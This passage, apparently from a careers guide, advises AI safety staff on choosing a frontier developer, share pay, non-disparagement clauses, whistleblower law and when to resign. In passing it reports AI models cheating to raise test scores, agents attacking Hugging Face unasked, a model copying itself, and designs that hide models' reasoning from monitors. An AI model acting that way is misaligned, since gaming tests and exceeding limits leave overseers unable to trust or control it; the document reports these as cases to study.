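How much the choice of company matters depends on the role. 80,000 Hours considers securing model weights useful at any company, but does not think the same of communications work. Other safety roles fall between these two. An alignment researcher who publishes her results helps every developer that reads them, so her employer matters less than it would if the company kept them secret. A tester's results are of little use unless somebody acts on them. A policy lead's role is close to communications work, because the company decides which bills she supports.

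As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests that a person worried about catastrophe should prefer a company that acknowledges the danger and has teams working on it. Someone might argue that a safety researcher should instead join the most careless company, since nobody else there would do the work. But the case of xAI supports 80,000 Hours' advice, because outside reviewers found no evidence in July 2026 that it had a meaningful safety team, and a tester there might find plenty of problems and have nobody to report them to.

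### The AI Safety Index

Those reviewers were working on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most detailed recent comparison of the companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as tests for dangerous abilities, bug bounties and whistleblowing policy. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the areas.

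| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The industry was weakest on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control.

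Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine open models, whereas a handful of closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is fair for some of the headings, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their priorities are not neutral, but a candidate with the same concerns may find them useful.

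The index has other limits. It relies mainly on what companies publish, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were true. It could not assess spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, so a security engineer learns little from the grades. The institute also admits that it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before METR's staff moved into Anthropic.

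On the institute's numerical scale, where a C is 2.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. The index is therefore good evidence that the top three companies do more than xAI. It is a weak basis for choosing among those three, and a candidate will learn more from the particular team and contract.

Comparisons of the models themselves can give a different order. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in late 2026 that covers 17 tests of how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two newer Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. These results are more useful to a customer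 choosing a model than to a job candidate, because a company could sell well-behaved models and still ignore its safety staff.

### Costly signals

80,000 Hours advises candidates to judge a company's plans more by credible signs, such as large spending and corporate deals, than by what the company or its staff say. It says most interviewers will be honest, but that they work there partly because they believe in the company's decisions.

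In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that both endorsements applied only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. A company that never intended to pause could have said the same, so the endorsements are weak evidence that either company would. The institute's reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause alone.

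When a company gives up money over an issue, that is better evidence of how it will act, but only on that issue. Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract shows that it will give up revenue to keep some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not whether it would stop training a model it couldn't control. Its recent decision to delay a training run is more relevant to that question.

Candidates can also look within a team for evidence that the company has made sacrifices for safety. A manager who says that safety comes first should be able to describe the last time the company lost a customer, delayed a launch or gave up a large amount of computing power because of the team's work. If the manager can't think of an example, the team may never have asked for a major sacrifice.

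### Pay in shares

Most frontier developers pay employees partly in shares, or promises of shares, that vest over several years, meaning that an employee earns them gradually and loses any unvested shares if she leaves. 80,000 Hours calls the result "golden handcuffs", because some people stay longer than they think they should.

Suppose a candidate gets shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. If the share price has doubled by then, leaving costs her $2.5 million. So the better the company does, the harder it is to resign, even if it is doing well because it has started to cut corners.

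Anthropic's staff now have a large financial stake in its share price. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company listed in November, or about $44 million each. A safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost an employee with average holdings $4.4 million. Early staff hold much more than recent recruits, so the average exaggerates what a newcomer can expect. But estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* suggest that about 96% of the staff held shares worth more than $1 million.

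The rules on selling shares also affect an employee's independence. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. These rules let executives discuss sensitive information more openly with staff, which helps anyone whose safety work depends on knowing the company's plans. But a tester who discovers that the next model needs a long delay can't sell before the news lowers the share price, so her discovery will cost her money. She could limit the problem by arranging, when she joins, to sell her shares as soon as the rules allow.

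Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, although he recognised the conflict of interest. He wanted the money partly to donate, and also for his family, his security and the freedom to fund his own work later. He said he would keep reconsidering this and might give the shares up. One reader replied that people who assess whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee answered that his own shares hardly affected what he argued for inside the company, and that his friendships and his secure, prestigious job probably biased him more.

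Refusing shares makes an employee more credible to outsiders, many of whom suspect that companies talk about danger to attract investors. Owning shares may help inside the company, because she can tell colleagues that the delay she wants will cost her money too. The case for refusing is therefore strongest for people whose judgement outsiders need to trust, such as the author of a safety report.

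A company could avoid the dilemma by paying its safety staff the same total in cash. If it paid them less, some good researchers would choose capabilities jobs instead. Employees could also donate their shares. At Anthropic, those who joined after 17 May 2024 can pledge up to a quarter of their vested shares, and the company gives the same amount. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his shares. A pledge removes the employee's personal gain, but she may still want the share price to rise for the charities' sake.

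### Non-disparagement agreements

A confidentiality clause bars an employee from revealing a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause bars her from criticising the company, even if she uses only public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements by threatening them with the loss of their shares. The agreements also forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed, so outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. In June 2024, a campaign for a "right to warn" called for stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic had also used secret agreements with some departing staff, and in July 2024 it publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

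OpenAI said in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except in specific cases where the company and the employee agree not to criticise each other. It also said that its confidentiality clauses may limit what people can disclose publicly but allow reports inside the company and to regulators. An employee could therefore tell a regulator about a rushed safety test but might not be free to tell a newspaper. Candidates also have good reason to ask about the mutual agreements at the interview, because a promise of silence restricts a researcher who may want to warn the public much more than it restricts a large company.

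Breaking a non-disparagement agreement can be expensive. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, signed one when she left and later wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, and an emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. A policy lead at an AI company could sign the same kind of agreement, although Wynn-Williams's dispute was not about AI safety.

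A candidate should read the severance terms before she joins, while she can still turn down the job. She should check whether the company can cancel her vested shares, block their sale, or ask her for new promises after she leaves.

### Carlsmith's agreement on public writing

Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith spent a lot of time settling what he could publish. He agreed to get the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can write about anything else, including AI, without approval, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI, but they can't veto it.

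Under these terms, he could publish an essay in favour of an international limit on AI even if Anthropic's leaders disliked it, but he would need permission to say publicly that the company had rejected his advice about Claude. Some such restriction is hard to avoid, since no company will let every employee publish its internal work.

Carlsmith also said that if he found that, despite the agreement, he couldn't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. This condition also covers informal pressures that no contract can list.

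Other candidates could ask for more precise terms. A researcher might want an answer within ten working days, a written reason for any refusal, and a named person outside the product teams to decide disputes. She should also ask whether the company has ever stopped her future team from publishing a result. Few newcomers have Carlsmith's bargaining power, but anyone can ask for the existing rules in writing.

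### The reporting line

A safety employee's freedom to speak inside the company depends on who can overrule her. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell whether any body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they noted that Meta's framework gives the board no stated power over releases. At all three, a candidate should ask who would hear her objection if her manager rejected it.

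She also needs a way to complain about the executives. The institute gave OpenAI and Google full marks for having a separate channel for such complaints, and gave Anthropic and Meta zero. A zero may just mean that the institute found no information. Anthropic told it about a broader internal whistleblowing policy that isn't public, and an applicant could ask to see that policy before she signs.

A written channel does little good if staff are afraid to use it. The institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey. A candidate can ask whether the company has run one and how the safety team answered.

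### How the job affects judgement

Good terms protect an employee who wants to object, but the job may change what she thinks is worth objecting to. Auditors have a similar problem, because the companies they audit pay their firms. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) explains part of the US auditing scandals with a theory called moral seduction, which holds that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. One possible reason is that self-interest influences people automatically, while professional duty takes conscious effort.

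*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found in experiments that a tie to one interested side biased both what people said publicly and what they judged privately, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If people had only been trying to please their side, their private judgements should have been more accurate than their public ones. But the two were consistent, which indicates that people believed their own biased assessments.

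Disclosing a conflict of interest may not prevent bias. Decision Science News describes research by Daylian Cain, Don Moore and George Loewenstein, who found that disclosure can make advice more biased, partly because advisers then feel morally licensed to slant it. An employee who begins every post by mentioning her shares should not assume that doing so makes the rest balanced.

These studies were not about AI staff, and a survey of researchers before they joined a developer and again two years later would be better evidence. Bias also has less influence when the facts are clear. A tester who sees a model copy itself to another computer will probably report it, whoever pays her. Bias is a greater risk in cases like Anthropic's decision on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold, which the company itself found uncomfortably subjective.

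An employee may also become less worried for good reasons. Her colleagues know about experiments that outsiders have never seen, and 80,000 Hours accepts that they might persuade her with good arguments. Carlsmith had published many of his main views before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

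That is reasonable, but he needs a way to tell learning from drifting. An employee who has learned something can usually name the result or argument that changed her mind and explain it to a sceptical friend. If she can't, or if every change of mind makes her job more comfortable, she should be suspicious. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and, where possible, spending some working time with an outside safety group. It warns against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success.

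### What to write down before starting

The best time to decide what would count as failure is before the first salary payment. A candidate about to become a tester might write something like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected achievements | Within a year, my team tests every major model before staff use it widely, and at least one result changes a release |
| Review date | Twelve months after I start, with a shorter check at six |
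| Conditions for leaving | The company twice releases a model that failed our tests without giving us a written reason; or it moves me to product work and won't move me back |
| Savings | Nine months of living costs in cash |

The achievements should be specific enough that she could fail to reach them. A goal like "improve the safety culture" would never give her a reason to leave, since she could always count a friendly conversation as progress. The achievements should also be things that would probably not have happened without her, or she will credit herself with work that someone else in the role would have done.

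She should schedule the review for just after a vesting date, when the next one is furthest away. If the review falls a month before a vesting date, she will be tempted to put off any decision until the shares arrive.

An employee's conditions for leaving should describe events rather than feelings, because people can get used to a level of risk that would have horrified them a year earlier. They can't easily deny that the company released a model that had failed its tests. The employee may still decide to stay when a condition is met, for example because a new safety chief has just arrived. She would then have to write down her reasons for herself, which makes it harder to stay without noticing that things have changed.

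Her savings should not consist of the company's shares, since the scandal that makes her want to leave could also lower their price. If she spends $10,000 a month and might need nine months to find another job, she needs $90,000 in cash. A large mortgage can make those savings inadequate. The typical home in San Francisco, where many of Anthropic's staff live, sold for $1.7 million in October 2026, and employees may be able to borrow against their shares to buy one. An employee who does so needs both her salary and a high share price to keep her house.

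Finally, she should give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in the industry and ask him to call her on the review date.

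## Raising objections and deciding when to leave

Suppose a company releases a model that failed a tester's checks, and nobody will give her a written reason. This may meet the conditions she wrote down before starting for when to consider leaving. She can first object in several less drastic ways, though some of them limit what she can do later.

### From an internal memo to a public resignation

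The tester risks least by objecting inside the company. She writes to her manager, names the decision, explains what she found and asks for an answer by a certain date. She may lose some goodwill, but she also creates a record that she raised the problem early, which will help if she later has to show why the company turned against her.

A joint letter spreads the risk of retaliation, because managers can't easily punish one signatory among many. The "right to warn" campaign of June 2024 used one, signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the letter's main complaint, that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns. But a joint letter can include only what every signatory accepts, so it is usually vaguer than one person's memo.

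Disagreeing in public while keeping the job is riskier. An employee who does this may lose access to sensitive projects without being told why, and her confidentiality clause may prevent her from using her best evidence. She can use that evidence in a report to an authority, such as a state attorney general. The law forbids companies from punishing staff for some such reports, but she may have to sue to enforce that protection, and colleagues may stop confiding in her.

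A safety researcher who resigns quietly loses her salary, her unvested shares and her place in the company's discussions, and hardly anyone learns why she left. If she resigns publicly, she loses the same things and may also put off future employers, but colleagues, legislators and the public learn what worried her. Which option is hardest depends on the person. A researcher with two other job offers, for example, may find it easier to resign than to spend a year arguing with her employer in public.

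### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

An objection carries more weight when the objector might resign. A manager who ignores an objection usually loses nothing. But if he believes the objector will resign, he risks losing her work, the months it takes to replace her and perhaps some of her friends, all of which he can avoid by giving way. Once she has left, giving way won't undo the loss, so a threat to leave works only before she carries it out, and only if he believes it. An employee with savings and another offer is easier to believe than one whose wealth is all in unvested shares.

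Exit can also weaken the people who stay. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service after lorries began to compete with it. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained most loudly, but they switched to lorries. Safety teams have the same problem, because resignations leave the remaining staff who want to object with fewer allies. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, Fortune (2024) listed three other departures that year and asked whether the company's safety team was being hollowed out.

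Staying can also weaken an employee's objections. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues let them state their doubts as long as they stayed on the team. Their objections were easy to discount because everyone knew what they would say and that they wouldn't resign. A safety employee who objects to every launch and then helps with it may be discounted in the same way.

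Hirschman also pointed out that leaving doesn't always protect the person who leaves. Unlike a customer who escapes bad service by changing railways, a researcher who resigns from an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. In such cases, Hirschman thought the real choice was between voice from inside and voice from outside. The decision to resign therefore depends partly on what a former employee can still achieve.

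### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all pressed for more cooperation on safety across the industry. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni was trying to keep models' written reasoning monitorable. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it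 with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, so he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak, OpenAI's main contact for METR's investigation, had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang worked on alignment and had signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later the company called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

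Each of them reports hearing a different reason. Korbak says it was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni says it was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang says it was opening an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access, and that she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself.

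On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid and unsure which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and continue working with independent assessors. The company's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In the full statement, printed in The Indian Express, they referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

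The central facts are therefore in dispute. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled or who received it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though all three were dismissed at the same time. This is good evidence that OpenAI had a reason it didn't give them, but that reason could have been a suspected leak it couldn't prove. Balesni has said part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

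Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It counts in the company's favour that in November it instead named METR as one of its four outside assessors. His other worry, that staff are now afraid to talk to outside assessors, is harder to discount. Even assessors who work in the company's offices will learn little if staff don't want to be seen speaking to them.

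There are earlier cases of the same kind. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner's account, as summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, is that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said the firing had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

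Whichever side is right in the October case, an employee whose job is to talk to outsiders will be an obvious suspect when information leaks. She therefore needs written permission specifying whom she may talk to, about what and through which channels. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but using them also destroyed records that might have cleared him. An employee dealing with assessors should keep to channels the company has approved, even if they are less convenient.

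### What followed three public resignations

Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon all resigned publicly because of the dangers of AI, and the public responses were very different.

| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Work | Co-led the Superalignment team | Safeguards | Training frontier models |
| Warning | Safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | The companies were "gambling with our lives" |
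| Views of the post | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | Over 150 million in two days |
| At the company | Leaders publicly defended their commitment to safety | No visible change | Senior safety staff publicly agreed |
| In politics | Little | Little | Quick response from both parties |

Lichtenberg describes Leike's earlier post as nearly identical to Coxon's, which got about 25 times as many views. He suggests that the audience had changed. Opposition to data centres had become the majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, and it was strong by September. Lichtenberg also cites the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

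Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days after it came out. The outside investigators, with Korbak's help, had given the public a concrete example of AI agents doing what nobody had asked them to do, and Leike had no comparable example to cite in 2024.

The political response to Coxon was quick, but it produced no federal law that autumn. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders the following week to hold a vote on their AI bill. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring every advanced model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch controlled by the companies. He used a fast-track procedure that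 a single objection can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul objected because the requirement might cover search engines and medical software. Paul offered a committee to study the question instead, but Kennedy refused.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI offered more reassurance than reform. That weekend, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman posted a joint note saying that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Later that month, OpenAI's board set up a safety committee that initially included Altman. Sharma's resignation had even less visible effect, and later the same month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

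Another departure in 2024 led a company to change its rules within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, putting nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. He had objected to a particular clause, which journalists could read and the company could delete without falling behind its rivals. Coxon's complaint was about a race between companies, which Anthropic couldn't end by changing a document.

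Laws also take longer than three months to pass, so it is still too early to conclude that Coxon's resignation changed no law. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to the sponsor of a California safety bill that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith", according to Fortune (2024). The governor vetoed that bill, but a year later he signed another, SB 53, which gives some AI employees the kind of protection the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted. Nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

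### The complaint that Coxon revealed nothing

Several journalists thought Coxon had raised the alarm without saying what was wrong. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he named no dangerous project, produced no emails and proposed no law. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no private information about what they did. Forlini accepts that Coxon might make it easier for other staff to speak, but thinks a more specific warning might already have led to change.

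Coxon never claimed to have caught Anthropic breaking a rule. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. His main claim was about what the people building AI believe, which colleagues could confirm without leaking anything. Evan Hubinger did so the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

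Forlini's criticism is stronger as advice to the next person who resigns. A senator who hears that researchers are afraid still doesn't know what to put in a bill. Coxon could have recommended a law or a particular limit on self-improving systems without revealing any secrets. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, which did protect him against the suspicion that he was promoting its stock. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

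### Staying to object, or moving to METR

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job as head of alignment science. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. This assessment is more useful to the public than his estimate of the chance of extinction, because he runs the work and knows its state.

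Hubinger's statement also shows how a resignation and a current employee speaking up can reinforce each other. Coxon's resignation drew attention, and Hubinger's statement made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood. If Hubinger had resigned too, he would have lost his influence over Anthropic's alignment research. But publicly opposing a specific release would be a harder test of Anthropic's tolerance.

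Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher who publicly called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", has since left for METR. Josh Engels has moved there from Google. People who make this move can no longer object from inside the company, but they keep some of the knowledge that made their objections valuable, such as which records exist and which answers to distrust. The main weakness of a public resignation is that the former employee's information goes out of date. Joining an assessor avoids this because its agreements with companies can bring in new information. METR needs to keep such recruits out of judgements about former employers whose shares they still own.

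### Legal protection in December 2026

The most relevant law in force is *California SB 53* (2025), which forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules. Those rules include a duty to follow the safety framework that the company publishes under the law.

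"Catastrophic" is defined narrowly here. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, the threshold set in Anthropic's draft bill. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control. An employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met this test, but she could have reported the company if it later broke a legal duty to disclose the incident.

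The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A dangerous-capability tester almost certainly qualifies. Coxon, who worked on training models, probably would not have, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations. To be protected under this law, an employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or fix the problem. Reports to journalists or METR don't qualify. The law may therefore protect a tester for sending a memo to the attorney general but not for sending the same memo to a newspaper, and she should see a lawyer before doing either.

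Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and share reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except any the report accuses. An employee who sues first has to show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In a case like the October dismissals, a company held to that standard could not simply cite a breach of trust. But the three dismissed employees would first have to show that the law covered what they told OpenAI's managers, and a warning that future models may become harder to monitor might be too general.

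No federal law gives AI employees comparable protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal law covering warnings of danger applies only to government employees, and that the protections for private employees mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so one of these protections may apply to its staff if they tell the financial regulator that the company misled investors about a safety risk.

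The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further than California's law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that a company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover warnings about security flaws that could let someone steal an advanced system, and let people report to Congress as well as to regulators and managers. An employee who wins would get her job back with twice the pay she lost, and no contract could make her give up these rights or go to arbitration first.

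Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating after the midterm elections. An employee deciding what to report in December has to rely on current law, and even California's law could change. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act would replace the states' frontier safety laws with federal rules.

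### Taking a job in order to blow the whistle

Some people consider joining a frontier developer so that someone inside can sound the alarm. Joe Rogero of MIRI sympathises with the idea but has three doubts: a newcomer may never see the important information, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and the evidence may not convince outsiders.

His doubt about access is only partly right. Anthropic's policy guarantees that at least 200 employees see its complete risk reports, which is under 4% of the staff, so a recruit can't assume she will be among them. But access depends on the job as well as seniority. Balesni joined OpenAI after publishing his paper on monitorability in July 2025, and about a year later he was discussing future model designs in a channel that included the chief scientist. Rogero adds that some current employees say privately they would blow the whistle if they saw imminent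 danger. A newcomer might still help as a second witness, since Coxon's account was much harder to dismiss once his colleagues had confirmed it.

Rogero thinks that a company will keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive work even if the law stops it from firing her. An employee may therefore save her one disclosure for something decisive and wait too long. The October dismissals support his view, since three people who say they leaked nothing lost their access. But there are other ways to warn people. California's anonymous channel lets an employee report more than once, and Kokotajlo kept influencing the debate after he left OpenAI, though he could no longer see what it was building.

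Unclear evidence is the most serious problem. There may never be one obvious moment when a model becomes too dangerous, and a graph that frightens a researcher may mean nothing to a legislator. In 2024 Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* admitted that warnings about AI had begun to feel tedious, because the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. Rogue agents have since made the danger easier to explain, but it is still very hard to prove that a particular company is about to cause a catastrophe. It is easier to prove that a company broke its own written rule. If a tester has a failed result, the rule that should have stopped the release, and the launch date, an attorney general has something to investigate.

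Suppose, as an invented example, that a recruit has a 10% chance of ever seeing decisive evidence, a 50% chance of acting in time and a 30% chance of convincing anyone who can stop the company. There is also a 30% chance that nobody else would have reported the evidence. Combining these doubts, her chance of making the difference is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45%. That could be worth a great deal if her warning prevented a catastrophe, but she would spend the rest of her time doing the ordinary job. If that job does harm on balance, a small chance of giving a decisive warning is a weak reason to take it.

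### Signs that a role has stopped working

Most safety roles that fail do so gradually, without a scandal that would justify a public resignation, so a few signs are worth checking at each review.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The work has changed no decision in a year | Every model passed its tests | Whether anyone would have acted on a bad result |
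| Duties have moved towards the product | A short emergency before a launch | Whether the manager has set a date for moving back, and kept to it |
| The company has cut contact with outsiders | A leak inquiry or new legal advice | Whether there is a written rule and an approved channel |
| The company has broken up the team | The work now happens closer to the product | Who has the team's budget and its right to object |

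The first sign doesn't suit every job. A security engineer may keep thieves out all year without changing any decision, so she should ask whether the company fixes the weaknesses she reports. An alignment researcher can ask whether anyone has used her results to train or monitor a model.

When a company breaks up a team, its announcement may not show whether the work will continue. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It later disbanded the team and moved the seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. An employee in this position should ask which powers she has gained and lost.

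A single sign is a reason to ask the manager for a specific change within, say, three months. If nothing changes, or if several signs appear together, the employee should look for another job before making her last objection, so that she can truthfully say she will leave if the company refuses. If it does refuse, she should think about who will take over her work. A tester loses little by leaving if nobody reads her results. If they still reach the person who approves releases, she might do better to stay until the company has hired a capable successor, unless staying means helping to release a model she believes is dangerous.
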